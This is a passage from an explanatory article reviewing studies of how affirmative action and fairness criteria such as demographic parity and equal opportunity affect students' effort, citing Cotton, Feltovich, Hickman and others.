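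The result is less informative about total welfare. Pupils received the same amount of prize money under both rules but studied more when prizes were reserved, so as a group they were slightly worse off unless the learning itself was valuable. Average scores for all pupils were nearly the same, at 8.68 questions with reserved prizes and 8.60 without.

Only 118 of the 992 pupils ever used the website, so the study-time figures depend on few people. Small cash prizes also differ from a university place, although Cotton and colleagues calculate that the reward per hour was of a similar order of magnitude. They defined the groups by school grades, so they could measure incentives without the influence of racial stereotypes, but race-based admissions may involve such stereotypes.

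### University admissions and effort at school

Studies of actual admission policies have found different effects. Cotton and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Ferman and Assunção, which found that black secondary-school pupils' test scores fell in response to a quota at elite universities in Rio de Janeiro. *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2024) found that minority students' preparation for college improved under affirmative action, mainly in the top half of the test-score distribution, where the policy most increased the reward for effort.

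The difference may depend partly on how many members of each group were just short of a place and how many would have got in anyway. A policy's effect in one country is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another where the admission standard is much higher or lower.

The 2023 US Supreme Court ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina changed the rules in the other direction. In Cotton and colleagues' model, ending reserved places would lead most of the disadvantaged group to make less effort and its ablest members to make more. But American colleges mostly gave such applicants preference without reserving places, so the prediction may not fit them exactly.

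Hickman's estimates for American college admissions, which use the auction methods described earlier, come closer to comparing policies by welfare. According to Cotton and colleagues, he compared colour-blind admissions, proportional quotas and bonus points for minority applicants, and found that affirmative action increased minority students' skills overall. But he calculated the effects of each policy from a model fitted to data, rather than observing students under all three.

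### How an experiment could compare the other criteria

None of these studies compares demographic parity with equal opportunity or equalized odds, but Feltovich and colleagues' design could be adapted to do so. In their last version, the employers accept every qualified member of the advantaged group, so equal opportunity would require them to accept everyone with an unclear result in the players' group too. The model predicts that 80% of players would then make the effort, compared with 20% under demographic parity. Even if players responded only half as strongly as predicted, as they did to differences in reward, the share making the effort would differ by about 30 percentage points between the two criteria.

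Equalized odds would lead to the same 80% in that version because both groups take the same test. To distinguish the two criteria, equalized odds and equal opportunity, researchers would need a test that was less accurate for one group. They would also need to let employers change their standards for both groups, as the firm did in the running example, and count the employers' payoffs as well as the players'.
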